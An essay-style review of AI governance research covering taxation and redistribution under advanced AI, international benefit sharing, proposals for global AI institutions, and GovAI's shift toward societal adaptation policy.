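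In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) work out what governments could tax instead. Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but the company had no input into the analysis. The paper considers a future where machines can do almost all valuable work and divides the transition into two stages.

In the first stage, labor earns less and less, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying mainly on consumption taxes here. They show that a constant consumption tax at rate *t* has the same effect as a tax of *t*/(1 + *t*) on both wages and the wealth people already own. For example, a 25% tax on spending works like a 20% tax on both. A consumption tax therefore keeps raising money from people who live off their wealth, without penalizing them for saving.

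Poor people spend a larger share of their income than rich people do, so a consumption tax alone takes a larger share of their income. An equal payment to everyone can reverse this. With a 25% tax and a payment of $5,000, someone who spends $10,000 before tax gains $2,500, while someone who spends $1 million loses $245,000. But a billionaire who spends little would still pay little tax, and could use the rest of their fortune to gain political influence.

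Taxes on capital have a different weakness, which is that they can discourage investment. An investor who needs a return of 5% to build a data center may cancel the project if a tax leaves only 4%. But if the project earns 25% because the company has no serious rivals, economists call the extra 20 points rent, and the government can tax most of it without stopping the investment. Korinek and Lockwood would tax rents heavily and mostly avoid taxing the normal return in the first stage. However, rent is hard to tell from a reward for risk, because an AI company that earns 25% may have survived a race in which most investors lost everything.

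The main proposals differ in what they assume about the labor share.

| Instrument | What it taxes or pays | Assumption about the labor share | Best objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital tax | Profits, dividends or wealth | A fall moves more income within reach of the tax | It can discourage investment or drive it abroad |
| Automation tax | Robots, computing hardware or the replacement of workers | Labor still earns enough to be worth protecting | Officials can't easily tell a machine that replaces workers from one that helps them |
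| Tax on AI use | Sales of AI services, or tokens, the pieces of text a model processes | Useful at any level, as long as people still buy the services | It makes useful work more expensive if businesses pay it |
| Basic income | Regular cash for everyone | Most needed if the share falls far, but then wages can't fund it | It gives most of the money to people who don't need it |
| Public wealth fund | Returns on shares the state owns | Pays more if a fall in the share raises profits | The state has a financial reason to go easy on firms it regulates |
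| Broader ownership | Shares that individuals own | Protects people against a fall if they keep the shares | Poor people may have to sell early |

Korinek and Lockwood distinguish between taxes on AI equipment and taxes on AI services. A tax on computing hardware discourages companies from building it. A tax on tokens does less harm if only final consumers pay it, through the same system that collects value-added tax (VAT). A person with a chatbot subscription would pay the tax, but a hospital that uses AI to read scans would not. This design is sensible, but it would miss most business use of AI. Governments could tax that use only indirectly, through a general tax on the goods and services that businesses sell, so the general tax would have to raise most of the money.

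The paper allows that the case for taxing automation is strongest early in the transition, while labor's share of income is still fairly high. If redistribution is costly, a robot tax can encourage inventors to build tools that make workers more productive, but this no longer works once AI has made most labor nearly worthless.

In the second stage, which is far more speculative, autonomous AI systems own much of the economy and use a growing part of its output for purposes that benefit no human consumer. A consumption tax then misses most of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing the AI systems' capital to harvesting, because the more people take now, the less remains to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate on that capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%. If the capital is worth 1,000 and grows by 100 in a year, people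 would take 40 and leave 60 to accumulate. But a government able to collect this tax from autonomous AI systems would already have solved much of the problem of controlling them.

### Cash and shares

A basic income of $1,000 a month for every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly three-fifths of what the federal government collected in 2025. In the largest American trial, which Sam Altman helped fund, 1,000 people with low incomes received that amount for three years. They worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than a comparison group that received $50 a month. The trial suggests that people don't stop working when they receive cash, but it can't show what would happen if everyone received the money and few jobs were available.

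Basic income also leaves people dependent on annual decisions by politicians. A wealth fund may give them a somewhat firmer claim. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue since the 1970s and pays residents a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025, but politicians now regularly fight over the amount. Korinek and Lockwood favor such funds as insurance, because the funds' shares would bring modest returns if AI stalls and large ones if it transforms the economy.

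A fund large enough to replace wages would be enormous. A fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would need about $6.7 trillion to give every American adult $1,000 annually. At the same rate, the government's original $8.9 billion investment in Intel would provide each adult about $1.33 a year. A fund works best as insurance if the government buys shares early or takes them in place of tax, because shares in AI companies will be expensive once the companies are very profitable.

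Individuals could also own the shares themselves, which Korinek and Lockwood call universal basic capital. This would make them less dependent on the government and, if the shares carried votes, give them a say in how companies behave. But someone who has lost her job may need to sell her shares just before they become valuable. A rule against selling would prevent that but would leave her without money when she needs it.

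### Proposals and laws

AI companies have proposed versions of most of these instruments. In May 2025, Dario Amodei suggested that about 3% of the revenue from AI use could go to the government for redistribution. On the $14 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic later reached, that would be $420 million, or less than $2 per American adult. In October 2025, Anthropic published a list of ideas for research that included token taxes if AI causes moderate disruption and national wealth funds with stakes in AI if change is faster. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and a shift in taxation from labor toward capital.

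Such proposals are evidence that the companies take large changes in income seriously. The companies also have a financial interest in how the proposals are designed. A fund that owns AI shares would give voters a reason to want AI companies to be profitable, while a tax on computing hardware would only raise the companies' costs.

American legislators have been more interested in making companies pay directly. In September 2025, Senator Mark Kelly proposed a fund, paid for by AI companies, to support workers and infrastructure. In a report on AI and jobs the following month, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a robot tax on large corporations. No major economy appears to have enacted a general token tax or a wealth fund specifically for AI profits.

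The measures that have become law are older or less ambitious. In 2017, South Korea reduced a tax break for investment in automation. Newspapers called this the first robot tax, although it imposed no new tax. Britain, France and several other countries tax the revenue of large digital platforms, but they designed these taxes for search engines, social media and online marketplaces. The American tax law of July 2025 created investment accounts for children, with $1,000 from the government for those born between 2025 and 2028. These accounts are a small form of universal basic capital and don't help adults whose jobs are at risk.

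That same law permanently let companies deduct the full cost of most equipment, including AI chips, in the year they buy it. Korinek and Lockwood point out that when a company can also deduct the interest on the loan that paid for the equipment, the tax system may subsidize the investment. US law has therefore moved away from taxing automation, contrary to the direction of the debate.

### Sharing with other countries

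All these instruments mainly help people in the country that adopts them. The GovAI report *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) considers how people elsewhere could benefit and describes three motives for sharing. Some supporters want to reduce poverty and speed up growth. Others want poorer countries to be able to build and regulate AI for themselves. The leading AI states may want customers, allies and support for their rules on safety or exports.

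These motives can conflict. The United States might offer a country cheap computing power on condition that it buys cloud services only from American companies. That would serve American strategy and might raise the country's income, but it would make the country more dependent on foreign technology.

Dennis and colleagues compare three things that richer countries and companies could share.

| What they share | Examples | Main advantage | Main drawbacks |
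|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power, data, training for engineers | Recipients can build systems for local needs and languages | Each resource is of limited use without the others, and recipients could build dangerous systems |
| Access | Subsidized subscriptions, cloud services, open models | Recipients avoid the cost of developing a model | People need electricity and internet access, and some may misuse powerful models |
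| Money | Cash transfers, company shares, a global fund | Recipients can spend it on what they need most | Donors have little incentive to pay, and officials may misuse the money |

Resources are hard to keep within a country. In 2022, only about a fifth of the AI researchers who had trained in India reportedly stayed there, so a training program could supply engineers to California instead. Access to AI is easier to provide, but about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet, and price can still be an obstacle for those who have it. When the report came out, a year of ChatGPT Plus cost $240, at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries.

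Market forces may solve part of this problem without any agreement. Prices for a given level of AI ability have fallen quickly, and Chinese open models are only months behind the leading American models. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes this passive spread from deliberate sharing. The passive spread weakens the case for subsidizing access to ordinary AI services but not the case for sharing money, since a worker who loses her job to AI gains little from being able to download the model.

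### The security cost of access

Sharing access to a powerful system may also give it to people who want to use it for cyberattacks, biological weapons or surveillance. The risk depends on the method of sharing. A company that runs the model on its own servers can watch for misuse and block accounts, but it can't take back the model's weights once it releases them. Dennis and colleagues therefore suggest controlled access at first, along with checks on how people use shared computing power.

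Those controls put the recipient at risk. A health ministry that relies on an American model could lose it during a trade dispute, and might then be worse off than if it had never adopted the model. The report notes that leading states could withdraw promised benefits or use them for coercion. Open weights remove that danger, but they also make it impossible to withdraw a model from a terrorist group. Countries could reduce this conflict by sharing narrow tools, such as those for diagnosing disease or forecasting harvests, and keeping tighter control over general systems with dangerous abilities.

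Sharing money or technology can also affect a race between states. Suppose a country has a 10% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and competing costs 8. It expects to gain 2 by racing, so a credible promise of 5 for staying out would persuade it to stop. But if the leading country shares technology that doubles that chance to 20%, the expected gain from racing rises to 12, and a promise of 5 is no longer enough. Dennis and colleagues cite modeling by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe that shows a similar danger. Sharing money is safer than sharing technology, although a country could spend the money on chips.

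### The gap between rich countries and the rest

Rich countries redistribute far more money at home than abroad. OECD governments spend about 21% of national income on pensions, healthcare and other social programs, while the main donor countries gave about 0.33% of theirs in foreign aid in 2024. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 donors exceeded the UN target of 0.7% in 2023. Unlike a laid-off clerk in Ohio, a call center worker in Manila cannot vote for US politicians who promise to tax AI companies.

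The consumption taxes that Korinek and Lockwood recommend would not close this gap. Since 2025 the Philippines has required foreign providers of digital services to pay its 12% VAT, so if Filipinos spend $100 million on foreign AI, the government can collect $12 million. But when an American bank replaces its call center in Manila with an American AI system, the Philippines loses the wages and has no new purchase to tax. The global minimum tax doesn't help much either, because the extra revenue goes first to countries where companies already book their profits. The Philippines would need a share of the AI company's profits or a transfer from the American government.

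The second part of the 2021 agreement, which would have let countries tax some of the profits that the largest multinationals make from local customers, never took effect. Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports that participating countries have asked the OECD to plan further work on taxing the digital economy. In separate talks at the United Nations, some governments want a duty to renegotiate tax treaties that don't fit a planned convention, according to Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*. The United States walked out of those talks in February 2025. The American economist Clausing proposes bringing US corporate taxation closer to international efforts in *The future of US international corporate tax reform*.

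Others have taken up Dafoe's question about a global tax system, mostly as part of a wider debate about multinationals. His more specific question, whether AI assets are too tied to one place to be moved abroad to avoid tax, has received much less attention. GovAI studied a narrower version of it by comparing the costs of data centers in two countries. It has not studied how companies' choices would change with tax rates, which an official would need to know before deciding how much tax AI companies could bear.

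GovAI *pursued* the full question of how countries should share benefits, and some of the same researchers have continued this work elsewhere. Chinasa Okolo, for example, co-wrote the GovAI report and *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), which looks for ways to balance access and safety. The GovAI report leaves open how much each country should receive, whether poorer countries should get more, and who should distribute the money within a country. It suggests that a UN dialogue on AI governance could discuss such questions. That would give the recipients a voice, but it couldn't make the countries that host AI companies pay.

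## Ideal governance

A stronger institution might be able to make countries share their gains from AI, which a UN dialogue can't do. In the agenda's third cluster, Dafoe asks what global arrangements people would choose if they could cooperate well enough, including who may build which kinds of AI, for what purposes and within what limits.

Dafoe gives two reasons for studying ideal governance, even though it is a remote prospect. People who know what they want are better able to steer toward it, and rivals may cooperate more easily if they have a goal that appeals to all of them. He also thinks the work is useful now, because present problems resemble future ones. Countries running a joint AI lab today would have to assure their citizens that nobody could misuse it, and assure everyone else that it was no threat. A future world body would have to do the same for more people, with more at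 stake.

The cluster covers values and principles, institutions and mechanisms, and positive visions. Dafoe looks for principles that will "learn with us", because people may be wrong about their own values. His questions about institutions include who decides, by what voting rules, and what stops decision-makers from abusing their power.

His positive vision relies on the gains from safe AI being so large that rivals would be foolish to fight over their shares. Suppose that if two countries race, AI has a 60% chance of turning out safely, and the winner takes 90% of the benefits. If they cooperate, the chance is 90% and they split the benefits equally. With even odds of winning, each country expects 30% of the possible benefits from racing and 45% from cooperating. A country would have to be more than 81% sure of winning to prefer the race. But this won't persuade a government that mainly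 wants to stay ahead of its rival, since an equal split gives it no lead however large the total is.

### A direction from every starting point

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, the main early work on values, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) assume that superintelligence, meaning general AI far beyond human ability, will arrive this century and be able to do almost all work. They ask how these unusual circumstances should change people's views, whatever those views are, without defending any one ethical theory. They call this a "vector field" approach because it treats each political position as a point with an arrow showing which way someone who holds it should move.

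If AI made the world economy 50 to 75 times larger, a conservative who opposes a basic income and a social democrat who supports a small one should both view the idea more favorably, even if they still disagreed about the amount. Paying everyone $40,000 a year would have cost several times what the world produced in 2017. In the larger economy it would cost about 5% of output, and discouraging people from working would matter much less.

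Bostrom and colleagues leave out any shared direction of change that nobody would want as a general rule. For example, if superintelligence gave each of two states a stronger reason to attack the other, both would be pushed toward war, but neither would want everyone to act on such reasons.

Three of their conclusions concern who gets what:

- *Universal benefit* means that everyone exposed to the risk receives a share of the gains. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would still be in danger if it went wrong, so in fairness she should benefit if it goes well.
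- *Magnanimity* means that the powerful give at least a little. If a very rich state could end world poverty with 0.1% of its income, the step from nothing to 0.1% would matter far more than the step from 0.1% to 10%.
- *Continuity* means avoiding needless upheaval, both the kind that gathers wealth and power into fewer hands and the kind that reshuffles them unpredictably.

Universal benefit is the easiest for people in any position to accept, and GovAI's Windfall Clause was one attempt to put it into practice. Continuity is less neutral than it looks, because a landless laborer might welcome a reshuffle that a landlord fears. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that people who start out poor would gain, on average, from swapping places at random.

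Magnanimity sets a very low standard, since a dictator who owned nearly everything could meet it by paying generous pensions. Bostrom and colleagues deal with power separately, arguing that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives, so it makes sense to agree in advance to spread power as well as money. They leave designing institutions that could do this to later research.

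### Security against autonomy

In the agenda, Dafoe identifies two conflicting principles that seem crucial. Security includes keeping AI safe and being able to stop a catastrophe, while autonomy includes personal freedom and national sovereignty. The 2018 paper with Bostrom and Flynn calls for "conditional stabilization", meaning that someone must be able to intervene if the world would otherwise fail to prevent a catastrophe. That might take a single world authority, intensive global surveillance or the suppression of dangerous knowledge, any of which would also help create the robust totalitarianism that Dafoe fears.

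Whether a world authority would be safer than many separate AI projects depends on the size of the risks on each side. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 projects can build dangerous AI and each has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Over ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. A world authority that replaced them with one equally careful project would cut this to 1%. If the authority had a 2% chance per year of falling under a tyrant's control, the chance of that within ten years would be about 18%. Someone who considered the two outcomes equally bad should prefer the authority. But if only ten projects could build dangerous AI, the chance of catastrophe without the authority would be about 10%, and the authority would be the more dangerous option.

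The number of capable projects could grow quickly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, the cost would fall to a thousandth of its starting value in six years. An authority that began by inspecting a few giant data centers would eventually have to watch much smaller ones to provide the same protection.

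Making stabilization conditional helps only if someone trustworthy decides when the condition is met, because an authority that gains powers in an emergency has a reason to declare one. The authority would also need its inspectors and equipment in place before the emergency began.

Dafoe asks which arrangement would infringe least on autonomy. His section on international security describes four possible agencies, from weakest to strongest:

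1. A standards agency defines what counts as safe.
2. A verification agency also checks compliance and authorizes countries to punish violations, as the World Trade Organization (WTO) does.
3. An enforcement agency has enough power to punish violations itself.
4. A development authority controls the dangerous technology and has a monopoly on it. In 1946, American officials proposed an Atomic Development Authority of this kind for nuclear materials.

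He considers the standards agency feasible and "almost certainly worth pursuing". The stronger agencies offer more security, but a would-be dictator would also gain more by capturing them.

### Safeguards for an imaginary agency

The agenda lists protections that countries have used against both totalitarian capture and the tyranny of the majority: free elections, protected political speech, independent courts, divided power, constitutional limits and federalism. It doesn't test them on an AI institution. A hypothetical test case is an agency that licenses large data centers and can shut them down. It has 40 member countries, and two of them, the United States and China, own most of the data centers.

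Elections would be hard to arrange. If every country had one vote, 21 countries without an AI industry could close every data center in America. If votes depended on computing power, the United States and China would decide everything. Requiring a majority of both countries and computing power would protect everyone, but it would also make action easy to block. Ordinary voters would have little influence under any of these rules, because they would elect a government that appoints a delegate who helps choose a director.

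A court could order the director to reopen a data center, but the judges might have to rely on secret evidence from the agency itself. They would also need someone to enforce the ruling. In 1986, the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to stop supporting rebels in Nicaragua. The United States ignored the ruling and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Free speech would let employees and journalists expose abuses, although a safety agency would have good reasons to keep some of its research secret.

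Dividing power is more promising. Suppose a shutdown needs approval from one or more of three bodies. Each has a 10% chance of being corrupt and, in a real emergency, a 10% chance of wrongly refusing to act.

| Approvals needed | Chance that corrupt bodies could order a shutdown | Chance that a necessary shutdown fails |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 27% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27% |

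A single body would have a 10% chance of each failure, so requiring two approvals out of three improves both security and autonomy. The calculation assumes that the bodies fail independently. If all three took advice from the same AI model, one hidden flaw could mislead them all.

Under federalism, members would keep every power they had not handed over to the agency. It could be allowed to close a data center, for instance, but not to censor a newspaper. This protects members best if they can also leave, but leaving defeats the purpose of the agency. North Korea, for example, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

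All these safeguards depend on courts and member countries being able to resist the agency. That is plausible if the agency only licenses other people's AI. If it also owned the most capable AI in the world, they might not be able to enforce their legal rights against it.

### One institution or several

Cihon, Maas and Kemp, two of whom worked with GovAI, drew on the history of trade and environmental agreements in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). Separate institutions can work against one another. For example, the 1987 treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and countries took almost thirty years to agree on a correction. A central body can prevent such conflicts, and small countries can more easily afford to take part in one organization than in a dozen.

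But large negotiations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The round that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to reach a cut of 38%. Strict rules may also drive away the powerful countries whose membership matters most, and an ineffective central body can make it harder to create a better one. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a badly designed central body could be worse than a fragmented system, and recommend watching whether existing organizations coordinate and fill the gaps. This is sensible advice about how many institutions to have, but they deliberately leave open how to design one.

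Ho and colleagues, who include Dafoe, start from the tasks that need international cooperation and group them into four possible institutions.

| Institution | Task | Existing model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on risks and opportunities | The UN's climate science panel | Scarce research and political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps check compliance | The UN's civil aviation agency | Standards that lag behind the technology |
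| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give underserved countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, which supplies vaccines | Spreading dangerous technology |
| AI Safety Project | Bring together researchers and computing power for safety work | CERN, the particle physics laboratory | Getting access to companies' models |

Their most practical idea is that countries could enforce safety standards by refusing AI imports from places that lack international certification, just as they can close their airspace to flights from places that lack it for aviation. This would put pressure on companies that need foreign customers without giving an international agency a police force. It wouldn't stop a government from building military AI for its own use.

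None of the four would itself punish violators or hold a monopoly, so the proposals resemble the weaker agencies in the 2018 agenda. Governments are more likely to accept such institutions, and a dictator would gain less from capturing one. The commission has come closest to existing, since the UN General Assembly decided in August 2025 to create a 40-member scientific panel on AI.

*Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* proposes an agency backed by the UN, national governments and companies. It lists democratic accountability and the centralization of power among ten challenges to the proposal.

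### A constitution for superintelligence

In his 2020 essay, Dafoe gave the name "constitution design" to the narrower problem of how the developer of a superintelligence should set up control over it and share what it produces. This version assumes there is a developer that a constitution could bind. Dafoe warns in the same essay that AI might instead arrive as many systems and services, none of them dominant, in which case a constitution for one project would settle little.

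Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave AGI development to companies under a government's rules and encourage people worldwide to buy shares in them. He considers this more practical than a new international project, especially if AGI is close. It also fits the 2018 paper's preference for continuity, since it relies on existing companies and property rights. But it does less to ensure that everyone benefits. A girl in Azerbaijan, for example, is unlikely to own shares unless someone gives them to her.

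In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, the philosopher MacAskill (2026) prefers a joint project between governments. The full proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, aims mainly to give the project a monopoly on developing AGI and to make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. According to Forethought's summary, *An international project to develop AGI*, the founders would be the United States, four English-speaking allies and four countries that are essential to making chips. Members would vote according to their investment and would ban the most advanced training runs outside the project. The United States would make everyday decisions, while the others would have real influence over a few important ones.

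Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* proposes modeling an international AGI project on Intelsat, the organization that built the first global satellite communications network. Intelsat's member states voted according to how much they used the system, and an American company managed it for the first 15 years. Intelsat shows that countries will accept such an unequal arrangement when they benefit from it. But the company could not have used telephone satellites to overthrow a government, so Intelsat is weak evidence that reserving a few decisions for member states could restrain whoever runs an AGI project. China is also not among the proposed founders, and the project would have no monopoly if China kept building its own AI.

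### Participation and open futures

*A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard et al., 2024) approaches values through democratic theory. It argues that technology should help people flourish, and that people can't flourish unless they run their own lives, which requires economic power and a say in the rules they live under. On this view, protecting privacy and preventing discrimination are not enough.

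Allen and colleagues disagree with Bostrom and colleagues about what participation is for. Bostrom and colleagues' 2018 paper suggests that a superintelligent AI might learn what people want without asking them, so voting might no longer improve decisions. It allows that participation might still be valuable in itself, or might come to seem quaint. Allen and colleagues see taking part as a component of a good life, so a government that guessed everyone's wishes perfectly without involving them would still deprive them of something. They also want people to keep a productive role in the economy, which a basic income alone would not give them. Their answer is richer than magnanimity but harder to agree on because, as they acknowledge, an authoritarian government could not accept it.

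Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes a "viatopia" rather than a final destination. A viatopia is a society on course for an excellent future without yet knowing what that future is, much as a teenager with no career in mind can still benefit from a good education. The essay rejects utopias because later generations usually find them appalling, and rejects solving problems one at a time because that gives no guidance when many huge problems arrive at once. Its provisional list of useful conditions includes material abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe, open options, and debates in which better arguments win over time.

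Keeping options open is a good answer to Dafoe's request for principles that learn. But the list also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements, which is in some tension with that openness. If a later generation decided that the arrangements themselves were a mistake, it would need a way to change them that a would-be dictator couldn't use.

### Whether blueprints are useless

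Dafoe made the best argument against this kind of work in 2020, when he predicted that any attempt to solve the international control of AI many years in advance was "almost guaranteed to fail". H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the need for global control. But the negotiations over that control in 1945 and 1946 depended on spying, quarrels over Eastern Europe and the personalities of a few officials, which no one could have planned for in 1913.

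He replies that people who try to plan learn things they can use later, even if they throw the plan away. He estimated that about 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from things like expertise, contacts and credibility rather than from the written results. This is plausible, but it doesn't favor ideal governance in particular. Someone who spends five years on export controls also gains expertise and contacts, and may be more likely to be present when governments negotiate.

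A better defense is that some conclusions last longer than others. A rule requiring licenses for training runs above a certain size may be obsolete in three years, but a rule that inspectors should not also command the police is likely to remain useful. Dafoe's objection also concerns plans made many years ahead, so it gets weaker as advanced AI gets closer.

### Where the work went

Different researchers worked on different questions in this cluster, and much of the work moved to other groups. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn *pursued* the question of values around the time of the agenda, and democratic theorists and Forethought later *took it up*. Researchers connected with GovAI *pursued* the question of institutions *in narrower form*, concentrating on weaker bodies that governments might accept. By 2025, GovAI had largely stopped working on the cluster.

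The Future of Humanity Institute, where the agenda began, closed in April 2024. When Forethought launched, it named the institute as an inspiration and listed viatopia among its possible research topics. But support for institutional design is uncertain even there. MacAskill described his proposal for an AGI project as part of a line of research he did not currently plan to continue, and MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) said the same of theirs in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* found more organized work on describing the problem than on drafting concrete proposals.

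Most of this later work addresses one of Dafoe's two reasons for the cluster, the need for a sense of direction. Much less addresses the other, the hope of giving rivals a shared goal. *Viatopia* says that almost no one has offered a positive vision of life after superintelligence, but its own list is too abstract to win public support. Allen and colleagues wrote for democracies, and MacAskill's founders are the United States and American allies. Dafoe wanted the section on positive visions to produce a short, appealing account of what Washington and Beijing could both gain by cooperating, but no one seems to have written one yet.

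## From transition questions to adaptation policy

After GovAI's researchers stopped writing about ideal institutions, they continued to study AI's effects on society but focused on how existing societies could cope with AI as it arrives. *Adaptation* means changing other parts of society to reduce the harm from a given level of AI capability and use. *Resilience* is a society's ability to keep adapting as AI changes. *Adaptive capacity* is how well a particular group, such as secretaries, could cope with a shock like losing their jobs. These definitions don't specify what kind of society should emerge from the transition.

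### A state capital without clerks

In a hypothetical state capital, 20,000 office workers each earn $50,000 a year, and AI takes over the work of 15,000 of them over five years. A researcher studying adaptation would ask which of them will struggle most, how long their unemployment benefits should last and which training courses lead to jobs. If all 15,000 eventually found work at $40,000, most retraining programs would count that as a success.

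A researcher studying the order that follows the transition would ask where the money went. The employers no longer pay $750 million a year in wages. If they spend $150 million on AI instead, they save $600 million, while the former office workers earn $150 million less. A 25% tax on the savings could compensate the workers in full, but the state may be unable to collect it. A government agency's savings stay with local taxpayers, while an insurance company's may go to shareholders elsewhere. The researcher would also ask whether the former office workers have less influence over a government that no longer needs their work. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* argues more generally that a labor market can keep people employed and still become structurally worse for them.

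The two approaches overlap, since a tax that compensated the clerks would also be a form of adaptation. The main difference is that research on adaptation takes the technology as given and, in practice, usually ownership and political power as well. That makes its answers usable sooner, but it can also make a bad political and economic order easier to bear without anyone asking whether to change it.

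### Harm without a culprit

In 2018, most analysts thought of AI risk as either misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, or accidents, where a system does something nobody intended. The agenda's political questions fit poorly into either category. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) added structural risk, which arises from incentives and circumstances. To identify it, they suggest asking whether the danger would have been about the same if one person had behaved better. Similarly, asking why a slope was so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the avalanche.

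Technology can create such a slope even when it works perfectly. Some historians think railways helped cause the First World War because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. Incentives can also make a technology more dangerous. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car had detected her in time to stop, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would look bad next to competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting their unit.

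Both examples have weaknesses. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. Federal investigators found that the Uber's safety driver had been looking at her phone, so one attentive person could have prevented the death. Structural and individual causes usually act together, and labeling a problem "structural" does not show which cause a government should tackle first.

The idea is still useful for political economy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention monopolies, job displacement and lost privacy as harms that AI could cause without any misuse or accident. In the state capital, thousands of people lose their work even though no employer abuses AI and no system fails. They concluded that AI policy needed historians and social scientists, and rules that bind competitors collectively. Adaptation can soften a structural harm, but under their approach policymakers would also consider whether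 to change the incentives behind it.

### Dafoe's case for work that is useful now

In his 2020 essay, Dafoe described three pictures of advanced AI: superintelligent agents, an "ecology" of many systems and services, and a general purpose technology. In the third, even mundane systems could lower labor's share of income, make repression cheaper, concentrate markets and shift military power. Much of the agenda's discussion of politics concerns these effects.

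Dafoe was writing mainly for longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future. He argued that inequality or weakened democracy could be a risk factor for catastrophe, much as smoking is for cancer. This gave people who cared only about extreme risks a reason to study wages and elections too.

The essay also gave them a reason to work on current policy. Nobody knew which picture was right, so Dafoe wanted the field to have experts in competition policy, trade, security and many other areas. He also thought research matters mostly for the expertise and contacts it produces, which was another reason to work on current policy.

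GovAI has since put this idea into practice on a large scale. In 2025, it received 18,000 applications for its three-month fellowships and hosted more than 70 fellows. According to GovAI, about 60% of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. Counting its papers therefore leaves out much of its work. But people who learn the field by working on current regulation may not learn how to think about a different political order, so the choice of training projects matters as well.

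In his *Handbook* chapter, Dafoe asks whether an existing institution fits a new problem. The institution should cover the right territory and subject, represent the people affected, and have enough skill and influence to act. Traffic safety agencies, for example, are a natural fit for self-driving cars. In the state capital, labor departments are a fairly good fit for retraining clerks, but no agency is responsible for deciding who should benefit when AI replaces them. That may be one reason policymakers pay more attention to retraining than to who benefits.

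The chapter also recommends "scalable governance", meaning solutions to present problems that would help with extreme ones later. A benefits office that can pay a million newly unemployed people within a week would qualify. A course that turns clerks into bookkeepers probably would not, because slightly better AI could do the bookkeeping. Dafoe offers no method for telling such cases apart in advance. Both texts favor researchers who begin with a problem that some institution already has. Neither drops the broad questions, though, and the chapter ends by calling for a field as ambitious as the changes it studies.

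### Avoid, defend and remedy

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) turned this preference into a framework. Three of the five authors worked at GovAI. They argue that governments cannot rely only on controlling which AI systems companies build and release, because the number of developers keeps growing as training costs fall. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained models using more computing power than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. A government that tried to restrict everyone able to build a given system would eventually have to supervise small companies and even private citizens. It could more easily keep monitoring the few companies with the most capable models.

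Safeguards inside the models are also unreliable. Some developers leave them out, users find ways around them, and people who obtain a model's weights can often remove them cheaply. Restrictions block good uses too. A model that refuses to discuss viruses is less useful to medical students as well as to terrorists.

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Controls on AI act on the first two steps. Adaptation can act on the other three by helping society avoid the dangerous use, defend against the initial harm, or remedy its effects.

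AI-generated videos could impersonate a candidate shortly before an election. To make such videos rarer, a government could criminalize this kind of interference, and social media platforms could require proof that a person is behind each account. To keep voters from being fooled, news organizations could attach records to genuine footage showing where it came from. If the videos still mislead many voters, an independent investigation could establish what happened, and in an extreme case the country could rerun the election.

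Adaptation also has to continue as the technology changes, so the paper describes a cycle of three steps:

1. The election authority looks for threats, for example by testing how well current models imitate candidates.
2. It compares possible responses, including their cost and their effect on free speech.
3. It introduces the most promising ones, measures how well they work and starts again.

National elections are usually several years apart, while new AI models appear every few months. An authority that learned only from its own elections would always be preparing for old technology, so it would also have to learn from votes in other countries.

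Romania used the last remedy in December 2024, when its constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports of a covert campaign on TikTok. The authorities had failed to stop the campaign in time, and many Romanians saw the annulment itself as an attack on democracy. This remedy requires someone to have the power to cancel a vote, and deciding who should have it is a question about political order that we can't settle by listing possible adaptations.

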